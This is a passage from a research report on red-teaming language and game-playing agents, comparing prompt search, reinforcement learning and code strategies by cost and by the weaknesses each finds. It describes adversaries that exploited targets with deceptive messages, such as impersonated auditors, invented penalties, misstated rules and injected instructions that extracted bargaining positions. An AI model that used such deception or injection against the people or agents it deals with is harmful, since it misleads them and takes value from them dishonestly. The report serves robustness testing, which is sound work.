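| Trained attacker model | 5 to 7 cents | $50 to $70 |
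| Code strategy, worded by a language model | 10 cents | $100 |
| Code strategy, messages from a template | 5 cents | $50 |

Message search has no upfront cost, but it costs more per game than any other method. When the target itself generates the simulated replies, one game takes 55 calls to the target and 80 to the adversary's model. The method suits a tester who wants to examine a few dozen negotiations closely.

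The trained attacker is cheap to run because its model is small, but it saves only 3 to 5 cents a game compared with a searched prompt. It would need between 36,000 and 61,000 more games to recover its higher initial cost. The reason to train one is that it may find a larger loss.

Code has its greatest advantage in long games with simple moves. Hennes and colleagues point out that a language model needs 1,000 calls to play a 1,000-throw game of rock-paper-scissors, while their method writes a reusable program in each of 20 rounds. With up to ten revisions per round, their method takes between 20 and 220 calls in total, less than a quarter of the calls needed for one game. Running the programs after that takes very little compute. The largest Gemma 3 agent played 43 bots 16 times each, which takes 688,000 calls at one call per throw.

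The comparison overstates the financial savings. A call that writes a long program produces far more text than one that predicts a single throw, and the programs came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma 3. Most of the advantage disappears in the ten-turn negotiation, because there are only five moves to automate and something still has to write the messages.

### When the target changes

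After the target is updated, the tester should first replay the old adversary, because an old exploit often remains partly effective and 200 games cost $10 to $20 with any method except message search.

After the prompt repair by Wang and colleagues, for example, Qwen3-32B earned an average of 5 points against the adversary that had beaten it in ultimatum bargaining. The reported confidence interval has no width, so the model apparently earned exactly 5 in every game. The adversary therefore still took 35 of the 40 points, down from 64 before the repair but more than the 21 that the unoptimised adversary had taken. A developer who looked only at the target's improvement from −24 to 5 might miss how much the adversary could still win with its old prompt.

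A trained attacker can remain partly effective after an even larger change. The buyer that Liu, Chen and colleagues trained against a Qwen3 seller kept about half its reward when GPT-5.4 replaced Qwen3 as the seller. Tabacof and Joglekar's smallest seller, by contrast, gained nothing against Claude.

If the old adversary no longer wins, the cost of adapting it differs by method:

- **Prompt search:** The tester can restart from the last four surviving prompts. One round of 12 variants costs about $25.
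- **Reinforcement learning:** Training can continue from the saved adapter. Fifty more updates cost about $216, though nobody has measured how many an updated language agent would require.
- **Code strategy:** If the program relies on a table of acceptance probabilities, 200 new recorded games ($20) are enough to fill the table again. A program that estimates the target's habits during play needs no change.
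- **Message search:** If the target itself plays the simulated replies, the method adapts without any extra work. A separate opponent model needs new records.

The code strategy takes the least work to adapt when the update only shifts the target's habits. If the new version stops conceding near the deadline, the tester will see from a refitted table that the plan no longer works and will have to find another.

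### Which weaknesses each method can find

In the table below, "evidence" means a result observed against a language agent, unless a different opponent is noted in the cell. "Argument" means a claim that follows from how the method works but still needs testing.

| Weakness | Prompt or message search | Reinforcement learning | Code strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon plans | Evidence of difficulty: written trade plans did not improve deals | Evidence: a buyer learned to open low and still close the deal | Argument: code can plan backwards from the deadline |
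| Deceptive language | Evidence: fake notices lowered a rival's bid | Evidence: attackers misstated which hand wins | Argument: out of reach unless a language model adds the words |
| Statistical habits | Evidence on programs: a language model predicted simple bots | Evidence on a neural network: new opponents beat a frozen bluffing network | Evidence on programs; weaker evidence on a language agent, from hand-written bots |
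| Private information | Evidence: injected instructions extracted bargaining positions | Argument: training rewards any question whose answer pays | Argument: code can use a disclosure only if the software passes it on |
| Rare states | Argument: near misses score nothing | Argument: without a win there is nothing to reinforce | Argument: game records seldom include them |
| Faults of format | Argument: the search keeps them if malformed games count | Evidence: sellers added terms that faulty software accepted | Argument: code can try odd inputs systematically |

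The evidence is strongest for deceptive language, where both prompt search and reinforcement learning succeeded against several language agents. Code has the best record of exploiting statistical habits, but almost all of that evidence comes from games against other programs. In the one result against a language agent, GPT-OSS-120B won less than a third of the rounds against adaptive bots, but people had written those bots.

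All three methods have difficulty finding weaknesses in rare states. Rahmani and colleagues warn that a reconstruction can match a target in the states the target usually visits but fail to match it in rare states that matter more. They also warn that different programs can behave almost identically over a limited number of games. In a negotiation, a program can partly address this by repeating the same offer five times, proposing a price of zero, or accepting an offer that nobody made. Such tests cover unusual sequences of moves but not unusual sentences. Running 100 of them, with ten games each, would cost about $100.

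The entry on format faults is based on Tabacof and Joglekar's sellers, which found a fault in the training software rather than in the buyers. This still shows that reinforcement learning can find such a fault without anyone looking for it. Prompt search could also find one, but Wang and colleagues excluded games with malformed output, so their search could not reward doing so.

### Knowing what the other side wants

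An adversary can have exactly the information it needs and still gain nothing from it. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino and colleagues had two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate the sale of a car. The contract had ten terms, including price, delivery date, model and warranty, and each side had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some negotiations, one side's prompt included a ranked list of what the other side wanted, along with advice to demand something in return for every concession and to offer just enough for the other side to accept.

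The researchers scored each deal from 0, the point at which a player would walk away, to 1, its ideal contract. There were 100 negotiations for each arrangement:

| Who received the list | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

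When only the seller had the list, its score fell by 0.044 and the buyer's rose by 0.069. The seller's fall is only about 1.7 standard errors, so by itself it could be chance. But the scores appear to cover only the negotiations that ended in a deal. If negotiations without a deal count as 0, the seller's average falls by more, from 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's stays at about 0.56. Counted this way, the list helped neither side, and its main effect was that the seller made fewer deals.

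The sellers took in the list but failed to use it well in their offers. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model extract each agent's beliefs from its written reasoning. Agents with the list had mostly accurate beliefs, although sellers' beliefs improved more slowly than buyers'. When sellers moved their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, they gained little or nothing on their own priorities in the same turn. A seller that gave up its preferred car model or interior ended up with almost the same price as one that did not.

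Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write a plan before each offer, naming one thing to give and one to ask for. Among agents with the list, deals became no more efficient and the share of failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%. A repetition with DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results. The buyer again gained 0.070 when only the seller had the list, and the seller lost 0.016, a change within the noise.

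This affects how to interpret the lower bound on exploitability that a prompted adversary gives. The list came from the other side's private priorities, so it gave the agent more information than a legal adversary may see, yet the agent still did not profit. A tester who concluded from these sellers' results that the buyer was hard to exploit would be mistaking the sellers' limitations for the buyer's robustness.

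The prompts may explain part of the failure. They included statements that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none, which is poor advice for an adversary that could win more by holding out. Nobody ran a prompt search, which might have removed those lines in its first round. Wang and colleagues' optimised prompts show that better instructions can make a large difference.

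Training can make a large difference too. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.4 with an ordinary prompt reached a deal with the seller in 91.8% of negotiations, and the trained buyer did so in 92.0%. But in those deals, GPT-5.4 captured 44% of the available savings and the trained buyer captured 84%. A tester who had only the prompted buyer would have reported a lower bound of 0.40 on the seller's possible loss, when the seller could lose at least 0.77. This comparison does not show that training beats prompt search, because nobody had optimised GPT-5.4's prompt.

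### Does safety training hold the adversary back?

If the adversary's model tends to avoid lying, the bound may be low even for a fragile target. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens in strategic games.

The indirect evidence suggests that safety training does not always stop a model from using deceptive strategies, at least in a game with imaginary money. Wang and colleagues started GPT-5.2, a safety-trained model, with a short prompt that told it to maximise its own payoff, with no instruction to lie. After the search, it impersonated auditors, proctors and system administrators, and invented penalties for bargaining too long.

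But the surviving prompts are a biased sample. The search would have dropped any prompts that GPT-5.2 refused or followed weakly, because they would have earned little. So the published messages cannot show how many profitable lies GPT-5.2 declined to tell.

Reinforcement learning may depend less on the model's initial willingness. When Piche and colleagues trained models against copies of themselves, the agents announced their hands honestly and then asked for all the coins. Lying would have gained them nothing, because their opponents asked for everything regardless of what they said. The same kind of training against GPT-OSS-120B produced the lie about scissors. But the attacker was a small open-weight model, and companies rarely let customers train their most capable models this freely.

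To check whether a model is reluctant to deceive, a tester can write ten deceptive messages by hand, have software send them word for word at fixed points in the game, and compare the winnings with those of a model told to use the same ten tactics. If the scripted messages win more, the adversary's model is either reluctant or writing badly. To tell which, the tester can read the transcripts for refusals and repeat the test with ten honest arguments. A model that delivers the honest arguments well and the lies badly is probably reluctant.

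### An equal-budget comparison

No published study appears to have run all three methods against the same language agent with equal budgets. Hennes and colleagues compared written programs, a trained neural network and a language model as players, but these players faced programs rather than a language agent, and they used widely different amounts of computation.

*OptiArena* (Peng and Wang, 2026) is a useful example of how to budget a comparison. It tests whether language models can improve game-playing programs, giving each model five rounds of edits, the same minimal software and a fixed amount of feedback. It reports the cost of the language model separately from the time spent running the games. It also holds back some tests and disguises the games' surface features to check whether the improvements persist.

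For adversaries, the experiment could go as follows:

1. **Target.** Use an open-weight model on the researchers' own hardware, so that it certainly stays fixed, in the ten-turn negotiation. Keep half of the scenarios for the final test.
2. **Adversary's model.** Have one open-weight model play the adversary, write the prompts and write the programs. Otherwise a comparison between a searched prompt for GPT-5.2 and a trained 7-billion-parameter model would mostly compare the models. A second round can let each method use the best model available to it.
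3. **Budget.** Give every run 150,000 calls to the target, including calls in simulations, and the same limits on the adversary's computing and on human working time.
4. **Checkpoints.** Freeze the best adversary after 6,000, 30,000 and 150,000 calls, and have each one play 1,000 fresh games.
5. **Repetition.** Run each method five times. Report the average, which predicts what a single run would find, as well as the highest bound with a correction for the number of adversaries tested.

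The checkpoints matter because the ranking may change with the budget. With 6,000 calls, an attacker model can play 1,200 games, enough for about 19 updates, and the attackers that Piche and colleagues trained were still losing at that stage. Prompt search can try 60 prompts with the same number of calls. By 150,000 calls, the attacker model has had more than 450 updates, while prompt search may have stopped improving long before.

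Comparing winnings would leave most of the coverage table untested, so the researchers should also plant known weaknesses in copies of the target. One copy could concede sharply in the last two turns, another could believe any claim about a rival offer, and a third could reveal its lowest price when asked in a particular way. Others could follow a fixed pattern of concessions, give in to a rare phrase, or treat an unreadable reply as acceptance. Because the researchers know how much each weakness is worth, they can calculate what share of that value each method found.

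If the target is a hosted model at 1 cent a call, the 15 searches against the unmodified target would cost $22,500 in target calls alone, and searching for the six planted weaknesses would add $135,000. Using a small local model as the target would cost considerably less.

### Which method to try first

Whatever the access, a tester who can play the target should begin by replaying tactics that have beaten other agents, such as a misstated rule, a fake notice from an official and an invented rival offer. At 10 cents a game, 100 games with each of the three cost $30. After that, the choice depends on access and money:

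| Situation | First method | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only transcripts of past games | Code strategy based on a reconstruction | Test it on the target as soon as live play is possible |
| Hosted target, up to about $300 | Prompt search | A code strategy if the target's offers follow a pattern |
| Hosted target, a few thousand dollars | Prompt search | Reinforcement learning that starts from the best prompt |
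| Target with open weights | A short prompt search | Three or more reinforcement learning runs |
| Hundreds of simple moves per game | Code strategy | Reinforcement learning if the program finds nothing |
| Strict limit on calls to the target | Code strategy tried out on a reconstruction | A prompt search with few candidates |

A $300 budget covers the example's prompt search and its 1,000 fresh games, which together cost $226. We recommend starting with prompt search because of its low cost and the evidence that it finds deceptive language, though it may not find the largest loss.

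Rate limits can matter as much as money. At 60 calls a minute, the prompt search takes less than two hours and the three training runs take 40 hours, not counting the training itself. A strict daily limit on calls may make reinforcement learning against a hosted target impossible, whatever the budget.

Reinforcement learning is also more useful if the developer runs the cheaper search first. The search transcripts may reveal a fault in the game software that an attacker model would otherwise spend its whole run learning to exploit. They may also show that an attacker can talk the target into selling below its cost. The developer should fix that weakness before paying for reinforcement learning, so that the attacker has to find a new one.

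## How loose has the bound proved, and what does it show when an adversary fails?

Researchers can measure how much of a target's exploitability an adversary misses only when they can calculate that exploitability exactly. Most of the evidence therefore comes from poker and board games, with targets that follow a simple rule or a table of probabilities.

In the final version of their paper, from 2022, Timbers and colleagues tested an adversary that combines a neural network with a search. At each turn, it does the following:

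1. It calculates how likely each possible hidden state is, given the target's policy and the moves so far.
2. It draws one of these states at random and simulates the game from there, taking the target's moves from the target's own policy.
3. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the network estimates the payoff from that point.
4. After many simulations, it chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one.

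Training teaches the network to predict the search's choices and the final payoff. The table gives the adversary's winnings as a share of what a perfect adversary would win.

| Target | Game | Share of the exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | Leduc poker | 98% |
| Moves at random | Limit Texas hold'em | 90% |
| Always calls | Leduc poker | 99% |
| Always calls | Limit Texas hold'em | 97% |
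| Always raises | Limit Texas hold'em | 89% |
| Unfinished equilibrium strategy | Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards | 96% to 99.9% |
| Unfinished equilibrium strategy | Scotland Yard, a chase game, on four small maps | 95% to 99.9% |

The bound was never more than 11% too low here. The last two rows are the most informative, because only those targets respond to the state of the game. But the adversary had the exact probability of every move the target might make, which testers of language agents rarely have. Each experiment also used about 128 of Google's AI chips to play the games and four more to train the network.

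### A simpler adversary that sometimes wins more

Local best response needs no training at all. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, designed it for no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount they have. It tracks the probability of each of the 1,326 hands that the target could hold. To value a bet, it assumes that the target either folds at once or that both players check or call until the end. When there is no earlier bet to match, the formula is

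value of a bet = P(fold) × pot + (1 − P(fold)) × [P(win) × (pot + bet) − (1 − P(win)) × bet]

where P(win) is the chance of beating the hands that the target would not fold. Suppose the pot is 100 and the adversary has a 60% chance of winning, so checking is worth 60. If it bets 100, the target folds 30% of its hands, and the adversary wins half the time against the rest. The bet is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 100) = 65, so the adversary bets.

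These assumptions are crude, but the adversary plays legal poker, so its expected winnings are still a valid lower bound. Timbers and colleagues compared it with their own adversary in limit hold'em. The figures are NashConv, in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of poker's two forced bets) per hand:

| Target | Exact | Learned adversary | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
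| Always calls | 2,330 | 2,270 (97%) | 2,310 (99%) |
| Moves at random | 8,800 | 7,960 (90%) | 5,690 (65%) |

Local best response does well against the caller because its assumption about the rest of the hand is exactly right. Against a random player, it ignores the chance that the opponent will fold a winning hand at a later turn, so it probably undervalues staying in the hand and betting again. The learned adversary had no such assumption built in. Its small deficit against the caller could be chance, since each figure has a standard error of up to 30.

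### Why more options can lower the bound

Lisý and Bowling show why extra moves can hurt a flawed adversary, using a player that always calls in no-limit hold'em, where each side starts with 200 big blinds. A perfect adversary waits until all the cards are out and bets everything if it is more likely to win than lose. It does so with half its hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, which earns

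½ × (¾ − ¼) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand

Local best response bets everything as soon as its chance of winning exceeds one half, even if later cards could ruin its hand. It won 34 big blinds per hand, and 49 when the researchers made it check or call in the first two of the four betting rounds.

Betting too much too early also reduced local best response's winnings against Hyperborean 2013, a competition program that plays a strategy calculated for a simplified version of poker. Local best response won 1,048 thousandths of a big blind per hand when it could only fold or call, but 619 when it could also use 56 bet sizes. When it could use those sizes only in the last two rounds, it won 5,062.

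With another of their targets, we can measure both the optimisation gap, which comes from imperfect search, and the restriction gap, which comes from policies the method cannot express. This program distinguished every hand, but its strategy covered only four actions: folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and betting everything. It treated any other bet as one of these.

| Adversary | Actions allowed | Winnings, thousandths of a big blind per hand |
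|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | The four planned actions | 90 |
| Local best response | The four planned actions | −536 |
| Local best response | 56 bet sizes, last two rounds only | 2,403 |

With the four planned actions, the optimisation gap is 90 + 536 = 626, and the restriction gap is at least 2,403 − 90 = 2,313. A tester who solved the four-action game perfectly would therefore have found less than 4% of the target's known exploitability. The adversary did not need all 56 sizes, since it won 1,849 with a handful of bets, most of them outside the target's plan.

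The short menus that Gemp and colleagues used for language games carry the same risk.

The learned adversary also sometimes fell well short of the best known result. Against Slumbot, one of the top three programs in a 2016 poker competition, Timbers and colleagues' adversary won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Local best response had won 4,020 after its designers made it wait until the third round. The learned adversary therefore found less than a third of a known weakness in a strong player, although it had recovered at least 97% of the exact figure against players that always call. The comparison with local best response is only approximate, because Timbers and colleagues used a reproduction of the 2016 program.

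### When the rules limit what the adversary missed

If the rules prevent any opponent from earning more than M, an adversary that earns w falls short of the best response by at most M − w. This limit is sometimes tight even in a game nobody can solve.

The best-known case is the attack on KataGo, a neural network that plays Go far better than any human when it has time to search. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a much smaller network against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games while KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. Apart from sampling error, a perfect adversary could have raised that win rate by only 2.7 percentage points.

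The same reasoning applies to some of the language agents that Wang, Politi and colleagues attacked with prompts found by search. In their ultimatum game, the adversary can earn at most 70 points (100 minus a cost of 30). It earned 65 from GPT-OSS-120B, so the best response could earn at most 5 more. In their public project game, the same target paid the whole cost of the project, which left the adversary with the maximum profit of 70. The limit is informative only when the adversary earns close to it. Against GPT-5.2, the ultimatum adversary earned 39, so the best response could earn up to 31 more.

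### Two adversaries that seemed to meet a stronger target

Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go networks trained with the AlphaZero method, in which a network learns by playing itself. Their adversary won about 20% of games against the first and 40% against the second. A developer might have concluded that both were fairly robust and that the first was harder to exploit.

The researchers then trained the adversary on a curriculum. They started the target at one search simulation per move and raised this in steps to 800, training the same adversary further at each step. They report that its results rose to around 90%. Wang, Gleave and colleagues describe the same experiment less favourably, with 90% against the target without search and 65% at 800 simulations. By either account, much of the earlier failure was due to the adversary. The improvement also makes the ranking of the two networks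 doubtful, since one may just have been harder to learn against from scratch.

The Liar's Poker study is harder to interpret. Its adversaries trained for a million steps each and could win at most 2 units per round. Their winnings fell from about 1.0 unit per round to 0.25 as their target, the neural network Solly, received more training. If Solly played all three seats, the payoffs would average zero, so 0.25 is what an adversary gained by playing differently from Solly.

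One explanation is that Solly became less exploitable. *Beyond Reasoning* supports this by reporting that an adversary with hidden layers four times the size did no better. The adversaries also did about equally well in all three seats, so the result was not due to one unusually difficult position. Solly's results against elite human players were close to even, so it had plausibly stopped making its crudest mistakes.

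The other explanation is that later versions had weaknesses that a million steps of this kind of training could not find. The larger network used the same learning algorithm, so it rules out only network size as the adversary's limitation. Both figures are lower bounds on exploitability, so exploitability itself may not have fallen by 0.75.

I think Solly probably improved, because every version faced the same training procedure and early versions lost much more, but how much it improved is unknown. Training adversaries against the latest version for ten million steps, and starting some runs from adversaries that had beaten earlier versions, would help settle this.

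In the two-player game, relying on language models to test Solly would have been much more misleading, because a tester would have found no weakness. GPT-4.1 lost 0.19 units per hand and o3 lost 0.09, while a small network trained against Solly won 0.12, each with a standard error of 0.03. More recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also lost without help. These games were not a fair test of prompt search, because nobody had searched for better prompts or told the models to look for Solly's weaknesses.

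### KataGo's defences

Wang, Gleave and colleagues began with an adversary that tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early. The adversary won 99.9% of games after 20.4 days of computing on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used for KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that prevented KataGo from making such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

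A new adversary, trained from scratch against the repaired target, produced the 97.3% attack, which also works without the repair. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically predicts with over 99% confidence that it will win, often until one move before the capture. The adversary is a poor Go player in every other respect and loses to human amateurs.

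Training the second adversary took 2,223 V100-days and a curriculum of 28 stages, which ran from weak early versions of KataGo without search up to the latest version searching 131,072 positions per move. More search helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began including positions from the ring attack in its training, and the old adversary's win rate fell to zero in 50 games against one later version. After 1,155 more V100-days of training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against that version, which now searched 4,096 positions per move. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then attacked newer versions of KataGo and two defended targets of their own. One had gone through nine rounds in which it and an adversary took turns training. The other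 used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network from KataGo's.

| Target | Positions searched per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's V100-days | Target's V100-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 21,681 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 3,378 | 25,888 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 33,482 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 41,511 |
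| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 563 |

Each adversary's computing figure includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from. Wang, Gleave and colleagues had estimated that the first target took at least 15,881 V100-days to train, so the attack used between 10% and 14% of the target's computing. Only the vision transformer's adversary took more computing than its target, at more than four times as much.

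Each version of KataGo faced a different adversary, and lower bounds from different adversaries can't be compared directly. The rise from 47% to 75% is therefore not evidence that KataGo became more exploitable.

The nine rounds of attack and defence provide the clearest example of a misleading failure. In rounds 5, 6 and 8, the new adversary did poorly against the target it had trained to beat, so those targets looked robust. The round 9 adversary, which trained for longer, later beat all three, even when they searched extensively. A developer who stopped testing after the first failed attack, in round 5, would therefore have overestimated that target's robustness. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier adversaries had got stuck, not that those targets were safer.

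The same caution applies to the language agents that Wang, Politi and colleagues repaired, since they measured the repairs mainly against the old adversaries.

### Checks on a failed adversary

If an adversary uses its whole budget and only breaks even with a language agent, the agent may be hard to exploit. It is also possible that the method cannot express the exploit, that its search has stalled, or that the software contains a bug. Five checks can help distinguish these cases.

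**Planted weaknesses.** Copies of the target with known weaknesses, proposed above for comparing the three methods, can also test a single method. Timbers and colleagues found simple poker players particularly helpful in developing their adversary, because the researchers generally knew how much a perfect opponent would win against them. Piche and colleagues had a control of this kind, since their training had produced attackers that beat GPT-OSS-120B in the same game where attackers learned to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment agents.

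Suppose the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent has a certain kind of weakness. If the method finds 80% of planted weaknesses of that kind, then after a failed attack the probability is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) = 17%

If it finds only 30% of them, the probability is still 41%, so the failure is weak evidence.

This calculation assumes that planted weaknesses are as hard to find as real ones, which is often false. The tester should plant different weaknesses in copies of the language agent, some that are easy to find and some that are hard. One copy might always accept a low offer when the buyer mentions a rival, another might do so in one scenario out of ten, and a third only if the buyer first asks about delivery. Implementing the weakness in software makes its value easy to calculate. Adding it to the prompt is more natural, but the tester has to measure its value by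 playing a scripted exploit.

The tester shrinks the game until it is feasible to compute an exact best response, then checks whether each method finds it. Foster's matching pennies is already such a test, and an adversary that cannot learn to beat Gemma 4 there has a fault.

A small negotiation is a more demanding test. Suppose it has three rounds, the adversary can offer five prices, and the target can only accept or refuse. The target then faces at most 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 situations. Sampling its reply 100 times in each takes 15,500 calls, which cost $155 at one cent per call. If the target can also make any of five counteroffers, there are 5 + 125 + 3,125 = 3,255 situations and the cost rises to $3,255.

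The tester can work backwards through the estimated probabilities to find the best plan, then play it in fresh games. This check shows how well the methods search among prices, but not whether the target is vulnerable to particular words.

**Winnings against budget.** Fresh games at several checkpoints show how the winnings grow with the budget. The ring attack on KataGo, with the ban on early passes in place, produced an unusually clear curve:

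| Share of the target's computing | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 7.6% | 94% |
| 14.0% | 95.7% |

This curve flattens because the adversary has almost no games left to win. A curve that flattens at a low level is much harder to interpret. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the target from the nine rounds. It won 81% of games when the target searched 512 positions per move, but its win rate levelled off at 4% when the target searched 4,096. The adversary from round 9, which had used about five times as much computing, won 59% against the same target at that setting.

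The horizontal axis is the number of prompts tried for prompt search, updates for reinforcement learning, and programs for code strategies. If the curve is still rising at the end, the bound is probably loose. If it is flat and low, the tester should try new random seeds and a different starting point before concluding that the target is robust.

A language agent's reasoning effort plays a similar role to KataGo's search, so it makes sense to draw a separate curve for each effort level. Piche and colleagues beat their targets only at low effort. If an attack fails at high effort, the tester can train the adversary against low effort first and then raise the level.

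A method that starts from a known exploit, such as an old prompt, program or set of weights, doesn't have to rediscover the weakness. In Go, this raised the win rate from 0 in 50 games to 47%, though it took half as much computing again as the original attack.

The disadvantage is that the new adversary may stay close to the old exploit. When Tseng and colleagues started from an early adversary that had not yet learned the ring attack, they found a different weakness. KataGo of December 2023 gave away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating positions prevented it from recapturing, and it lost 91% of games when searching 512 positions per move. A tester should therefore run some searches from old exploits and others from scratch.

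Local best response won more than the learned adversary against Slumbot but less against a random player in limit hold'em, so neither method was better overall. For language agents, a second method is most useful when it misses different weaknesses from the first. A code strategy that wins by timing its offers, for instance, can show that a prompted adversary failed because it planned concessions badly.

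The second method searches for situations in which an agent does badly, and need not build an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which runs this search on a trained game-playing agent. MADRID needs no training and keeps a varied collection of the situations it finds. A similar search for a language agent could vary the product, the deadline and the opening message. An opponent may have no legal way to bring about the situations found, however, so a bad result in one of them can guide the next adversary but does not by itself give a lower bound on exploitability in the original game.

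If the adversary still fails after these checks, the tester can report which methods failed, what resources each used, and what share of the planted weaknesses each found. These results are useful evidence of robustness against similar attacks, but they don't set an upper bound on exploitability. Tseng and colleagues make a related point when they define a target's robustness as the least computing needed to train a successful adversary. A successful attack sets an upper limit on that amount, but a failed attack doesn't set a lower limit, because someone may find a way to train a successful adversary with less computing.

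### Where each method probably leaves the widest gap

These judgements combine results on different kinds of target.

| Kind of game | Method likely to miss most | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Many simple moves, with a weakness that is hard to put into words | Prompt search | The adversary's model has to recognise and calculate the exploit as it plays |
| Free conversation, where the result depends on persuasion | Code strategy that chooses only offers | It cannot express the winning words |
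| Long games with only a win or a loss at the end | Reinforcement learning from scratch | It may never win a first game to learn from |

Prompt search may miss weaknesses that a trained adversary would find. Language models lost to Solly while a small trained network beat it, but this is limited evidence because Solly is a neural network, not a language agent, and nobody had optimised the models' prompts. The ring attack on KataGo also suggests that prompt search can miss weaknesses. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many strong players used it, yet Wang, Gleave and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. A proposer that draws on familiar tactics would probably not have suggested the attack, although human experts could carry it out once they had seen it.

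The case against code in conversation is mostly an argument about its strategy class, and more computing would not help.

Reinforcement learning has the opposite difficulty. An attacker model can write any message, so its restriction gap is small in principle, but its optimisation gap can be very large when wins are rare. In Go, a network that had seemed robust lost most of its games once the attacker was trained with a curriculum. In a negotiation where the payoff is proportional to the price, the attacker gets useful feedback from the first game, and I expect prompt search to leave the larger gap once the budget allows several full training runs.
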